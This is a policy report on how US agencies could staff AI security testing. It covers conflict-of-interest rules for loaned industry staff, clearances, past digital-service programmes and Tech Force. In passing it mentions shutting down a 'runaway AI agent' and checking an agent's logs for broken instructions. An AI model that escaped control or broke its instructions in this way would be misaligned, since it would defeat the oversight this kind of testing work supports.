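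Section 207 applies after she leaves government. If she worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific parties, she may never represent someone else before the government on that matter. She can return to her old company, and the permanent ban does not by itself stop her from helping colleagues there as long as she doesn't contact officials. The ban also exempts purely scientific or technical information that she gives the government under procedures the agency accepts.

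Employers may restrict their staff more than the statute does. O'Brien and colleagues cite guidance from MIT's lawyers, who tell staff that if they work on a matter as a special government employee, they can't work on it when they return. If an AI company followed the same rule, its best evaluator could come back from government unable to work on the product she knows best.

Ethics officials have three main ways to deal with a conflict under section 208, including recusal and divestment. *Recusal*, the simplest, means that the employee stays out of the matter. A model tester who recuses herself from work on her employer's products and those of its competitors may have little left to do. *Divestment* means that the employee sells the interest that causes the conflict. Regular employees who sell for this reason can apply to defer the capital gains tax, but special government employees cannot.

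A *waiver* from the official who appointed her lets her work despite the conflict. The official must first decide in writing that her interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. Members of federal advisory committees are subject to a more generous test, which weighs the government's need for their services against the conflict, but that test does not apply to someone hired to run evaluations.

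### Unvested shares and a promised return

AI companies often pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares over several years as they "vest". The Office of Government Ethics advises that a potential conflict arises when the employee receives the units, even if none have vested. She normally cannot sell unvested units, so to remove the conflict she would have to give them up or persuade the company to vest them early.

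Early vesting could count as outside pay for government work, which section 209 of title 18 forbids regular federal employees to take. Special government employees are exempt. Executive-branch ethics rules also cover payments of more than $10,000 that a company makes to someone because she is joining the government, outside its normal pay scheme. If she receives such a payment before she starts, then for two years she must generally stay out of matters in which the company is a party.

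A promise of re-employment creates a conflict of interest even for an official who owns no shares in the company, because section 208 treats the company's financial interests as hers for as long as the arrangement lasts. The same is true if she is on unpaid leave, because the company still employs her. Resigning with no promise of return removes this conflict, but the ethics rules generally bar her for a year from matters involving her former employer unless the agency authorises her to take part.

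Waivers are hard to justify for the experts agencies most want to hire. A senior researcher's unvested shares may be worth many times her government salary, so an official would struggle to call that interest insubstantial. Officials could more easily defend a waiver for someone with a small holding whose work is unlikely to affect its value.

### Would loaned staff favour their employers?

Companies have reasons beyond public service to lend people to the government. O'Brien and colleagues list better access, information and trust, and the prospect of contracts. They also point out that a company whose model was involved in a crisis could limit the damage to its reputation by joining the response. Its engineers would probably understand the model better than anyone else, so the agency would most need their help when their employer's stake in the outcome was also greatest.

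Worries about loaned staff extend beyond AI. Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of the IPA programme over privately employed people serving in federal roles, even though the programme excludes for-profit companies. An employee on loan could steer a purchase towards her employer, or she might accept its view of which risks matter. She may also learn what a competitor's unreleased model can do, and would still know it when she returns to her employer.

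The argument for admitting company staff is that companies have most of the relevant expertise. An agency that excludes them can turn to universities and nonprofits, but few people there have recently secured or operated the largest models. O'Brien and colleagues argue that conflicts of interest are less dangerous in a crisis, because the outsiders would be solving narrow technical problems for days or weeks, with no role in writing rules and little time to help their employers.

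That argument is stronger for some technical jobs than for others. An engineer who helps shut down a runaway AI agent has little room to favour anyone. A model evaluator makes many small choices about which questions to ask and how hard to push after the model refuses, and those choices could affect whether her employer's product passes. Her supervisor might not notice a weak test. Evaluation therefore needs tighter conflict-of-interest rules than emergency repair.

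O'Brien and colleagues suggest that Congress could limit the length of each assignment, require agencies to report their use of outside staff, and prohibit those staff from making policy or writing rules. They also suggest that agencies could set up information barriers so that an engineer from one company never sees another company's data. These barriers work only if the agency has other people who can handle the data, and a centre with about 20 employees may not.

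### One researcher, three routes

Suppose the NSA's AI security centre wants a safety researcher from a frontier company to spend six months testing unreleased models on classified systems. She is a US citizen without a clearance. She holds unvested shares, and her employer has promised to take her back.

She has no clearance, so she faces a delay whichever route the NSA chooses. Top Secret investigations often take more than six months, so if hers begins on her first day, her assignment could end before she sees any classified material. The NSA could sponsor her early and let her stay in her company job while she waits, but the models she was supposed to test might already be on sale by the time she arrived.

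*An IPA assignment* is not available to her because her employer is a for-profit company. She could move to an eligible nonprofit, but she would probably lose her unvested shares and would need to work there for 90 days before the NSA could borrow her. The nonprofit could then lend her for six months and continue to pay her. Any vested shares she kept could still disqualify her from testing her old company's models.

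*An expert appointment* comes closer to working. The NSA could make her a special government employee, and her company could continue her salary and vesting. Six months of full-time work is 130 weekdays, or 1,040 hours, which just fits within the limit for special government employees, with only public holidays to spare. Any days she spent on unclassified work while waiting for her clearance would count toward that limit.

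The NSA's lawyers would then review her duties. The centre presumably has its own evaluators, so she could not just do the same work as them. If the lawyers approved a narrower role, in which she designs a test that nobody on the staff knows how to build, Section 208 would still bar her from running it on her employer's model if the result could affect the company's sales. She might also need to avoid competitors' models, because a poor result for a competitor could help her employer. She could develop the test on an older, openly available model and let NSA staff run it on the new ones, which would be useful but is not what the NSA wanted her for.

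*The Pentagon's talent exchange* is open to her because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Six months is within the permitted length, and her employer would pay her. But section 208 applies here too, and the exchange also bans her from access to non-public information of commercial value to her employer. Results from a competitor's unreleased model almost certainly fall under that ban. Even if the NSA gave her a waiver for her shares, the ban could keep her from seeing those results.

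She could avoid most of the conflicts by resigning, giving up her unvested shares, selling her vested ones and joining the NSA with no promise of a job afterwards. The vested shares might be hard to sell if the company is private. Few people would accept those terms for six months' work.

### Proposed changes to the law

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to let agencies borrow AI security specialists from for-profit companies, either by amending the IPA or by creating a separate exchange modelled on the Pentagon's. They would limit it to recognised experts, and to cases where an agency cannot get enough of that expertise in other ways. They advise against restricting it to declared emergencies, because agencies need to recruit and clear people beforehand and officials might stretch the meaning of "emergency".

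Amending the IPA would remove the first obstacle for the researcher in the example, but she would still need a clearance and have to resolve her conflict of interest. O'Brien and colleagues accept that ethics rules may also need to change for short assignments, but they leave the details to future research. They suggest studying how the Pentagon's exchange deals with company employees, which would be sensible before Congress copies the exchange for civilian agencies.

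Their preferred solution is a new hiring authority for AI security specialists in a crisis. Congress often creates such authorities in a sentence or two of the annual defence bill. The act for fiscal 2023, for example, let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts. A similar provision for AI could exempt agencies from ordinary hiring and pay rules and make it easier to dismiss people who perform badly. OPM could act faster than Congress by adding a category to Schedule A, but it has little power to raise pay.

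They propose a fast track for AI security specialists' clearances, with extra money for investigators. Agencies could run their other suitability checks during the clearance review, accept one another's clearances, and use interim clearances more consistently. One interviewee said that the Pentagon had recently begun issuing interim clearances in days or weeks. If so, agreeing on what people with interim clearances can do might bring the quickest gain.

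O'Brien and colleagues also want agencies to agree on how they treat past drug use. Applicants who used drugs within a year of applying are often disqualified, even if they used only marijuana and it was legal in their state. Agencies could consider a shorter period, or grant waivers to people with rare skills if an official documents the need. Either change could widen the pool of candidates, but exceptions for well-paid engineers might be hard to defend to other applicants held to the stricter rule.

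Some improvements need no new authority. The hiring proposals on rebuilding.tech include pooled hiring, in which several agencies recruit from one list of candidates whom experts have already assessed. In early 2024, OPM aimed to support 28 pooled rounds and expected 700 hires from them by September 2025. The proposals also call on OPM to review its 318-page hiring handbook, because many of its procedures are executive-branch policy, not legal requirements. Pooled hiring would mostly help with permanent posts, since it doesn't address the conflict of interest created by a company employee's shares.

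Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a pay system for AI and data science posts that is exempt from the usual federal ceilings. It also proposes AI career tracks in each military service and graduate scholarships for students who agree to work for the government afterwards. The scholarships would reach students before companies offer them large salaries, but would take years to produce experienced evaluators.

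Congress could enact some of these ideas in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800. Besides the training requirements for staff who buy AI, the House committee drafts included two recruitment pilots. Section 1106 would bring Tech Force into the Pentagon and assess applicants by skills instead of credentials. Section 1108 would test faster recruitment in critical technologies, with AI listed first. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the pilots are temporary and would not permanently change hiring or pay across the department. They also would not open the IPA to companies or change the treatment of unvested shares.

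The recruitment pilots could change or disappear before the bill becomes law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House and Senate were negotiating a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, and the talks were still under way in Huber's opinion column of 28 November, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine, a senior member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he expected the bill and the defence spending legislation to "get resolved at the same time", Defense Daily reported. It also reported that on 2 December, nine days before a government shutdown deadline, Congress had still not settled the spending totals.

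## What have public-interest technology programmes achieved?

Since 2012, public-interest technology programmes have brought hundreds of engineers, designers and data scientists into the federal government for limited terms. Most worked on websites, benefit systems and software contracts, and few did AI safety work. But the programmes recruited the same sort of people that a model-testing centre needs, on federal pay and under federal hiring law.

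### How the programmes hire and work

Engineers usually join these programmes for a fixed *tour of duty* and then return to the private sector. Presidential Innovation Fellows spend a year as senior advisers in an agency, while the US Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years. Staff at the US Digital Service and 18F, which helped agencies across the government, could stay for up to four years. A short tour makes federal pay easier to accept, because engineers give up a company salary for only a few years. But they may leave soon after learning how the agency works.

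The programmes' own technologists find and interview candidates, so personnel staff don't have to guess who can do the job. The Digital Service later tried the same approach on ordinary vacancies in the pilots it worked on with OPM at the Departments of Health and Human Services and the Interior.

Recruits then work in small teams backed by a senior official. President Obama called the Digital Service a "SWAT team", according to Route Fifty's *Civic tech leaders worry DOGE is ‘tarnishing’ its tools to improve government* (2025). The Digital Service was based in the White House budget office, so its engineers could often get decisions that an agency's own engineers would have waited months for.

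That access caused friction with chief information officers, who are legally responsible for their agencies' technology. In 2016, GAO's *Digital Service Programs* found that only one of four agencies examined had defined how its digital team and its chief information officer should work together. By 2021, all three agencies with such teams had done so. A team of outside AI testers would need a similar agreement with the officials who approve an agency's systems.

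### Five programmes and their results

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme began in 2012 and expected to have 55 active fellows in 2024. Its most lasting result was probably 18F, which a group of fellows founded in March 2014 at the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing.

*18F* had about 90 staff when it closed. According to We the Builders, a site by former staff, 18F worked on more than 450 projects in 11 years. With the Digital Service, it built login.gov, the secure sign-in service that many federal websites share. It also wrote a guide to help agencies vet and manage software vendors. Agencies paid 18F for its work, which according to Lawfare was meant to make 18F show them its value.

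The US Digital Service opened in August 2014, after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website. It had hired 152 people by June 2016 and employed more than 200 in April 2024. Its most useful result for AI hiring is probably its work on subject-expert assessment. It also helped the Department of Homeland Security set up three generative AI pilots, but these were meant to put AI to use rather than test it for danger.

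The US Digital Corps, launched in 2021, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. The General Services Administration hired the fellows and lent them to other agencies after asking both fellows and agencies about their preferences. Each fellowship was designed to end in a permanent federal job.

This matching avoided a problem at the much larger Presidential Management Fellows programme, which covered many professions. OPM chose 825 finalists for that programme in 2024 but left them to find an agency willing to hire them. In the ten years before the programme ended in 2025, an average of half the finalists never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which LawAI thinks deterred some agencies. A pool of approved AI experts could go unused for similar reasons if nobody is responsible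 for placing them.

The Defense Digital Service started at the Pentagon in 2015 and had 82 engineers, data scientists and computer scientists in October 2020, according to the 433rd Airlift Wing's *'Swat Team of Nerds' Tackles Tough Tech Challenges* (2020). It built rapid-response tools for the withdrawal from Afghanistan and databases for the transfer of aid to Ukraine. Its best-known project was "Hack the Pentagon", the federal government's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for each security flaw they find.

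In spring 2016 the Defense Digital Service gave registered hackers legal permission to attack five public Pentagon websites for just under a month, and hired the company HackerOne to run the programme. Previously, outsiders who probed a Pentagon website risked prosecution. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws that nobody had already reported. The programme cost about $150,000, half of which went to the hackers. Ash Carter, then Defense Secretary, estimated that an ordinary outside audit would have cost more than $1 million.

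The million-dollar figure is Carter's own estimate, and nobody audited the same sites for comparison. Still, the project is the closest of these examples to AI red teaming. A small team inside the Pentagon got legal permission for outsiders to attack the department's systems, and they found flaws its own staff had missed. The outsiders didn't need security clearances because the sites were public, but a classified nuclear-misuse test could not use people without clearances.

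### What the auditors could measure

GAO's 2016 audit is the main independent evaluation of the Digital Service and 18F. It covered 13 projects by the Digital Service and 32 by 18F, and included a survey of the agency managers who had worked with them. Managers were very or moderately satisfied in 23 of the 26 replies about 18F's projects and moderately dissatisfied in the other three. All nine replies about the Digital Service were positive, but four managers did not answer.

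These are good results, but the survey measured managers' opinions, and a manager can be pleased with a team that delivers late or costs more than a contractor would have. GAO also did not compare the projects with similar ones that had no outside help, so its survey cannot show how much difference the teams made.

The Digital Service's measures of its own success were weak. It had set goals for recruitment, better public services, and more and better technology vendors. Recruitment was the easiest to count, according to Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016). As evidence of better services, the Digital Service's administrator cited a million visitors to the College Scorecard, an Education Department website the team had helped with, but visitor numbers don't show whether anyone chose a better college.

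GAO asked the White House budget office to set outcome measures for the whole Digital Service. In 2021 the Digital Service replied that it preferred to report each project's challenge, solution and impact. The budget office told GAO in December 2022, and again in May 2024, that it would take no further action.

18F did more to meet GAO's requests. *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), by GSA's inspector general, criticised the team's plan to recover its costs, its agreements with client agencies and its billing. GSA accepted all seven recommendations and also gave 18F six outcome-based goals. 18F's acting director reported results against its performance measures in November 2020. 18F therefore had the better performance records of the two teams when it closed, which suggests that good measurement does little to protect a programme when a new administration has other priorities.

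### The AI Talent Surge

President Biden started the *AI Talent Surge* with an executive order in October 2023. The surge used existing programmes, career fairs and quicker hiring authorities to bring AI specialists into federal agencies. According to its progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2024), applications for AI jobs at the participating technology programmes were on average 288% higher in the month after the order than in earlier periods. The Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps together received more than 2,500 applications in two weeks.

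The US Digital Service had 3,109 new applicants, of whom 507, or about one in six, had expertise in AI or related work. It had hired 23 technologists by April 2024 and expected eight more AI specialists by 1 May. Even 507 applicants is a large pool for so few posts, which suggests that lack of interest was not the main limit on hiring.

Agencies hired more than 150 people outside the technology programmes between 30 October 2023 and 31 March 2024, as part of a surge in AI hiring. The surge's total had passed 200 by July 2024, against a goal of 500 by the end of fiscal 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In October 2024 the White House reported more than 250 hires, half the goal with 11 months left. Trump revoked the executive order behind the surge on 20 January 2025.

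The 250 hires probably include many people who could not test a frontier model, and far fewer than 250 may be AI engineers. The progress report's count of "AI and AI-enabling" jobs includes lawyers, economists, product managers and technical recruiters as well as data scientists and engineers. Agencies need people in these supporting roles too, and a centre without a recruiter may be unable to find engineers.

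More than 15 agencies had taken on at least one person by spring 2024. The progress report does not give the number of recruits who went to safety testing or defence. The priorities it lists were using AI in government, building the capacity to regulate it, and supporting research. Deirdre Mulligan, then the White House's principal deputy chief technology officer, wrote in 2024 that recruits had helped to develop policy on the government's use of AI and were informing work on the electricity grid and on faster permits. She described work on the safety of powerful models as still to come.

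CAISI's small staff also suggests that few recruits went into testing. It had about 20 employees in late 2025, and even if all of them had come through the surge, they would be less than a tenth of the 250 hires. However, other recruits may have left by then, and some national security agencies may have hired AI specialists without reporting it publicly.

New staff also sometimes lacked the tools to test AI. The task force in charge of the surge surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but a tester without computing power can do little more than read what a company has published about its model.

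### The DHS AI Corps

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the largest single team of the surge, the *AI Corps*. It was modelled on the Digital Service and aimed to recruit 50 people in 2024 through direct hire. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) reported the first recruits in June, and the corps had more than 30 members by the end of October.

More than 14,000 people applied to the corps, many of them from large technology companies such as Meta and Google, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. That is about 280 applications for each post. The corps built a generative AI tool for the whole department and helped its component agencies with their own projects. Its planned areas of work included fentanyl trafficking, child sexual exploitation, travel and immigration services, cybersecurity, and critical infrastructure.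 Most of this work involved applying AI rather than testing it for dangerous capabilities.

The corps may have lasted less than two years. In March 2026, FedScoop cited reports that it had disbanded and that the department had reassigned its remaining members. The department did not answer questions about it. Chris Kraft, who had led the corps, was by then chief information officer of the Secret Service, part of DHS. He was starting a ten-person AI group there on the same model. He said that a group inside one component agency is closer to the mission than a headquarters team from outside. The same may be true of AI testers, who need to know the secrets and habits of the agency they serve.

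### Fellowships with private funding

Some programmes outside government pay for people to work in it. TechCongress has placed technologists with members of Congress and congressional committees since 2016, with money from foundations including Ford. Its fellows can help write AI laws and question officials about them, but they work for the legislature and do not test models for agencies.

The *Public Interest Technology University Network*, the teaching network that Ford and New America backed, works at an earlier stage, with university students. It began with 21 universities, and its other funders included the Hewlett Foundation. It pays for courses, clinics and practical placements, so its results take years to reach an agency. A student who takes one of these courses still needs experience with frontier models, and usually a clearance, before she can evaluate them for the NSA.

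Horizon places people in Congress and the executive branch. In June 2026 it launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move experienced technical and policy staff into federal offices as soon as possible. It mainly sought people with expertise in both AI and a security field such as cyber, but it also invited specialists in one who were willing to learn the other quickly. Horizon runs a separate fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science.

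Horizon's funding has been controversial. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows through Horizon at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and congressional offices. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Critics told Politico that the fellows could draw officials' attention away from present harms such as bias and towards licensing rules that might favour leading companies, including OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had once funded.

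Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that its donors have no say in which fellows it selects or where they work. The offices that host the fellows also choose and supervise them. This answers the charge that donors direct individual fellows, but it does not fully answer the critics, because a donor can influence government by choosing which subject to fund. An understaffed office will accept free help with AI risk, and may then spend more time on it than on a subject for which nobody offers a fellow.

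A fellow who drafts legislation has more room to favour a donor's views than one who tests whether a model leaks classified information, unless the tester also decides which dangers the agency tests for. An agency could limit this risk by setting its own testing priorities before it accepts outside staff and by publishing who pays them.

Money from AI companies raises the same concern. In December 2023, Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The companies had a direct commercial interest in the rules those offices were discussing. Federal salaries would avoid both problems, but limits on those salaries led offices to look for outside money.

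### The closures and resignations of 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service. It became the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting campaign led by Elon Musk. Trump's executive order gave DOGE's purpose as modernising federal technology and software to make the government more efficient and productive, which was close to the Digital Service's old mission. Route Fifty reported that, in practice, DOGE led efforts to shrink the government and collect agencies' data.

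Former staff objected to this change of purpose. A founding member who left in 2018, speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2025) that the original aim was to solve hard technical problems so that government worked better, and was never just efficiency. The White House did not reply to Fortune's questions.

GSA closed 18F on 1 March 2025. Thomas Shedd, the former Tesla engineer in charge of the agency's technology division, told staff that GSA had identified their unit as non-critical. They received the notice overnight and immediately lost access to their email. *Interrupted projects*, a page by former staff, lists work that stopped with no time for a handover, including a more stable website for the National Weather Service. The former staff took their case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees.

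Critics also warned that vendors would find it easier to mislead agencies. The Intercept (2025) reported that GSA took the vendor guide offline with the rest of 18F's website and later restored it. One former employee said that Musk's companies had received $38 billion from the government and asked who would now spot a badly written contract. The employee had just lost a job and had reason to be angry, but the same worry applies to agencies that buy AI tests from contractors.

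The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*, relaying an April 2025 Politico report, says that the Defense Digital Service was down to a team of 14, and that its director, Jennifer Hay, and 11 colleagues accepted the administration's offer of deferred resignation. Hay said they had expected DOGE to call on them for its work on automation and AI, but it had sidelined them. All the employees Politico interviewed said they would have stayed if not for DOGE.

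DOGE may not account for the whole decline, since the unit had 82 people in 2020. The Pentagon then merged it with three other organisations to form the Chief Digital and AI Office, which became fully operational in 2022. Within this larger office, the unit may have lost some of its direct access to the Pentagon's leaders.

A Pentagon spokesperson said that the Chief Digital and AI Office would absorb the unit's functions. A departing employee expected the Pentagon to abandon the unit's work on countering enemy drones and recruiting technologists. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported that the office was also losing senior leaders and technical staff that spring, and that one official called it "clearly in crisis". A defence official replied that many of the staff changes were matching the office's workforce to its functions, and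 that it was continuing its mission.

The closures also prompted new attempts to work out what the teams had achieved. *Introducing Digital Service Retros* (Vinton, Overmann and Barofsky, 2026) announced workshops for former staff and the people who had worked with them. The workshops were open to anyone who had taken part in government digital services, so they were likely to attract people who believed in the work. A related project had already interviewed nearly 50 former federal technologists.

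Even so, participants in every workshop criticised their own federal programmes for having no shared strategy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results*. The Digital Service, 18F and other offices competed for limited resources and pursued separate goals. AI testing could develop the same problem, since CAISI, the NSA and the national laboratories all need the same few specialists and no agency now has the public lead.

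## Can Tech Force and a reserve of outside experts fill the gap?

By mid-November 2026, about 500 engineers had started work in federal agencies through Tech Force, half the number OPM had planned for the first cohort. Most of the projects OPM has described involve modernising software or applying AI, and no published figure shows how many of the 500 test or secure AI systems. The Strategic Reserve would provide outside experts when agencies need them, but six months after Trump ordered its creation, OPM does not appear to have published its rules, budget or membership.

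### How Tech Force works

OPM launched Tech Force on 15 December 2025, together with the White House budget and science offices and the General Services Administration. LawAI says the plan is to hire about 1,000 fellows a year, for one or two years each. Fellows need skills in software engineering, AI, cybersecurity, data analytics or technical project management. In *Making Government Cool Again*, Kupor (2025) presents the programme as a remedy for an ageing workforce. About 7% of federal employees are under 30, compared with about 22% of other workers. He wants most recruits to be early in their careers.

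OPM advertises the posts and assesses the technical skills of all applicants as a single pool. Agencies then decide whom to interview and hire, appoint their hires under Schedule A, pay them and assign their projects. Each agency's team reports to the agency's head or to someone the head chooses. Most large agencies were to have teams of 30 to 40 people, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

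According to press reports, the pay is roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, which is generous for a junior federal employee and close to the ceiling of the General Schedule. Mahmood's calculation that $50 million would cover a third of the fellows' salaries implies the lower figure, $150,000 for each of 1,000 people.

OPM named Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security among the host departments. They contain the NSA, the NNSA, CAISI and CISA respectively, so the main offices for AI safety work could take fellows if their leaders asked for them and found the money.

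### What the partner companies do

Tech Force began with 29 partner companies, including Google's public-sector business, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. OPM later added nine more, including Scale AI. Anthropic is on neither list. The partners provide training and mentors, nominate employees for temporary government service, and agree to consider fellows for jobs afterwards. Kupor also promised a fellows-only recruiting fair at the end of the two years. The partners' engineering managers can apply to lead the teams, which gives the companies a way to train their middle managers.

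Managers from these companies often hold unvested shares. According to LawAI, Tech Force expects employees of partner companies to resign or take unpaid leave while they serve. Tech Force also expects them to be able to keep deferred pay such as restricted stock and options, according to its website, but they are still subject to conflict-of-interest laws. Each company has to determine whether an employee's vesting must stop during her service, and the agency's ethics office may have to review her holdings again whenever she changes projects.

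Letting Tech Force managers keep their company shares suits modernisation work much better than model testing. Suppose a manager takes unpaid leave from OpenAI to lead a Tech Force team at CAISI. Because she keeps her shares and can return to her job, she would need a waiver to lead a test that might affect OpenAI's sales. She would rarely need one if she spent the two years replacing an old benefits system.

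Junior fellows usually have fewer shares, but many will want to work for a partner company. Discussing a job with a company would create the same conflict of interest as owning its shares. A testing centre could bar a fellow from testing models made by companies she hopes to join, but for an ambitious AI engineer, those could be most of the models the centre tests.

### Targets and results

OPM wanted a pilot group in place by spring 2026, perhaps as early as March, and the full cohort of 1,000 by September. Mahmood writes that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, although expressing interest takes less effort than applying. Demand has also grown for a separate programme run by the NobleReach Foundation, which helps OPM recruit. Its first cohort drew 250 applicants for 20 places, and later ones drew 1,300 and then 3,000, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster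 Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

Applications closed on 2 February. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). By May, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were working in June and about 500 by 17 November, when Kupor said the programme was "going really well". An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that hiring continues on a rolling basis and that Tech Force will reach its goal.

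Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, also gives the figure of 500 and says the engineers work at various agencies. There is no public count by agency or type of work. The best clue to what fellows do is the list of projects on the Tech Force website, which LawAI summarises as AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. Kupor's examples were defence problems that AI might solve, old software at the tax and social security agencies, and the Medicare system.

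On 30 June, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reported the launch of *War Force*, the Pentagon's own branch of the programme. One of its projects is a group that designs ways to find and strike distant targets, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. The group may well need reliable AI, but its main purpose is to build weapons systems. Some fellows could be doing safety work without public notice, especially in classified offices, but nothing in OPM's public description suggests that many are.

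Tech Force is also small compared with the government's recent loss of IT workers. Nearly 20,000 had left federal jobs since Trump returned to office, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (June 2026). After new hires, the net loss was about 16,700. Five hundred engineers would replace about 3% of that loss, and a full cohort would replace 6%. Most of those who left were probably not AI specialists, so the comparison is a better indication of agencies' general technical capacity than of their capacity to test models.

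### The hiring orders of summer 2026

Trump added to the demand for technical staff in June. His executive order of 2 June set new requirements for modernising federal cybersecurity, according to *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026). On 5 June, in section 5(a) of NSPM-11, he directed agencies to hire technical AI staff faster by using special hiring and pay authorities and OPM's talent programmes. Section 5(a) creates no new authority and sets no number or deadline. Its heading is "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", so an agency could comply by hiring people only to install AI tools such as chatbots.

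OPM gave more specific instructions on 30 July, requiring agencies to include dedicated hiring plans for cybersecurity, AI and other technical posts in the staffing plans due by 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. OPM encouraged them to use Tech Force, War Force and a scholarship programme for students of AI and cybersecurity. It also set government-wide targets for at least 33% of external hires to be early in their careers and at least 60% of external hires for the competitive service to come from candidate lists shared between agencies. Agencies must report progress every quarter. If OPM publishes those reports and they separate cyber posts from other technical ones, they may show how many cyber specialists the government hired.

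### LawAI's predictions and the first year

LawAI assessed Tech Force in early 2026, before any fellows had started. It considered the planned scale remarkable because the AI Talent Surge had hired only about 250 people in its first year and the last Digital Corps cohort had 70 fellows. Tech Force has missed its target but has brought in about twice as many people as the surge did. The two programmes hired for different mixes of jobs, so Tech Force may not have brought in twice as many AI engineers.

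LawAI was more worried about speed. Schedule A hiring can be quick, and OPM's assessment doesn't have to add more than a few weeks. But Kupor had said that fellows would go through the normal clearance process, which usually takes months. LawAI recommended interim clearances and strong backing from agency heads. It cited *Unit X*, a 2024 book by Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff about the Defense Innovation Unit. According to the book, clearances took days instead of months once staff knew that the agency's head or the White House cared about a case.

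The May figures fit LawAI's prediction, since most of the delay came after selection. Agencies had selected about 200 people, but about 190 of them had not started work. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding took a long time even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. The figures do not show how much of the wait was for clearances rather than other paperwork.

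LawAI did not foresee that veterans' preference could make it difficult to hire through Tech Force. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote in a post in August that it had. He spent time on administrative leave because of the post, which may discourage other officials from describing the problems they meet.

The third concern was placement. LawAI thought Tech Force resembled the Presidential Management Fellows programme because in both, OPM selects the candidates but agencies decide whether to hire and pay for them. Half of the earlier programme's finalists never found a federal post. LawAI preferred a matching system like the one that assigns medical graduates to hospitals, in which both sides rank their choices. It also wanted a senior Tech Force director in each agency, and money from Congress so that poorer agencies could take part.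 OPM offers candidates to agencies, which looks closer to the old model than to a matching system. Nobody has published the number of approved candidates who are still waiting, so it is not yet clear whether Tech Force loses as many as its predecessor.

LawAI's last question was how the government would keep the benefit when the fellows leave. Fellows on two-year terms will not finish until 2028. LawAI suggested that the White House give the fellows *non-competitive eligibility*, which would let agencies hire former fellows into the competitive service without opening the posts to the public. Three years of eligibility would let them work in industry and then return. LawAI also suggested sending existing federal employees to the partner companies so that permanent staff would learn some of the same skills.

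Kupor argues that departures will help the programme grow, because fellows who move on to good private jobs will attract the next round of applicants. This may work for a software project with a clear end. But in a testing centre, a fellow who waited a year for a Top Secret clearance would have only one year left for classified tests, and her replacement would have to start the same process.

### Could early-career fellows evaluate frontier models?

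Some of them probably could, since people with only a bachelor's degree have already done useful AI security work. A capable junior engineer could write the software that puts thousands of questions to a model, or search an AI agent's logs for signs that it had broken its instructions. It is harder to choose which dangers to test for, and to judge whether a model really can't do a task or the tester just worded the question badly. A junior engineer would need a supervisor with experience in both.

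Tech Force recruits supervisors for the fellows from industry. If they supervise testing, their shares create a conflict of interest again. An agency could instead pair the fellows with its own senior evaluators or with staff from a national laboratory. But CAISI has so few senior people that they might spend much of their time teaching.

Even so, ten engineers, or 2% of those Tech Force has placed, would increase CAISI's staff by nearly half. LawAI argues that evaluation falls within Tech Force's broad aims and that listing it openly would help recruitment, since it offers national security experience that engineers can seldom get elsewhere. Kupor said in November that he plans more tracks for particular departments, modeled on War Force and the NASA Force that OPM launched in March. A track for AI testing at Commerce or Energy would put LawAI's suggestion into practice.

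OPM would also need to select for the right skills. It planned to try using AI agents to interview Tech Force applicants, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. The agents, on a platform called CodeSignal, ask standard questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers. This could help a small staff get through thousands of applicants, but it is less likely to find someone unusually good at making a model misbehave. A more direct test would give each applicant an hour with an older model whose weaknesses the agency already knows, and count how many of those weaknesses the applicant finds.

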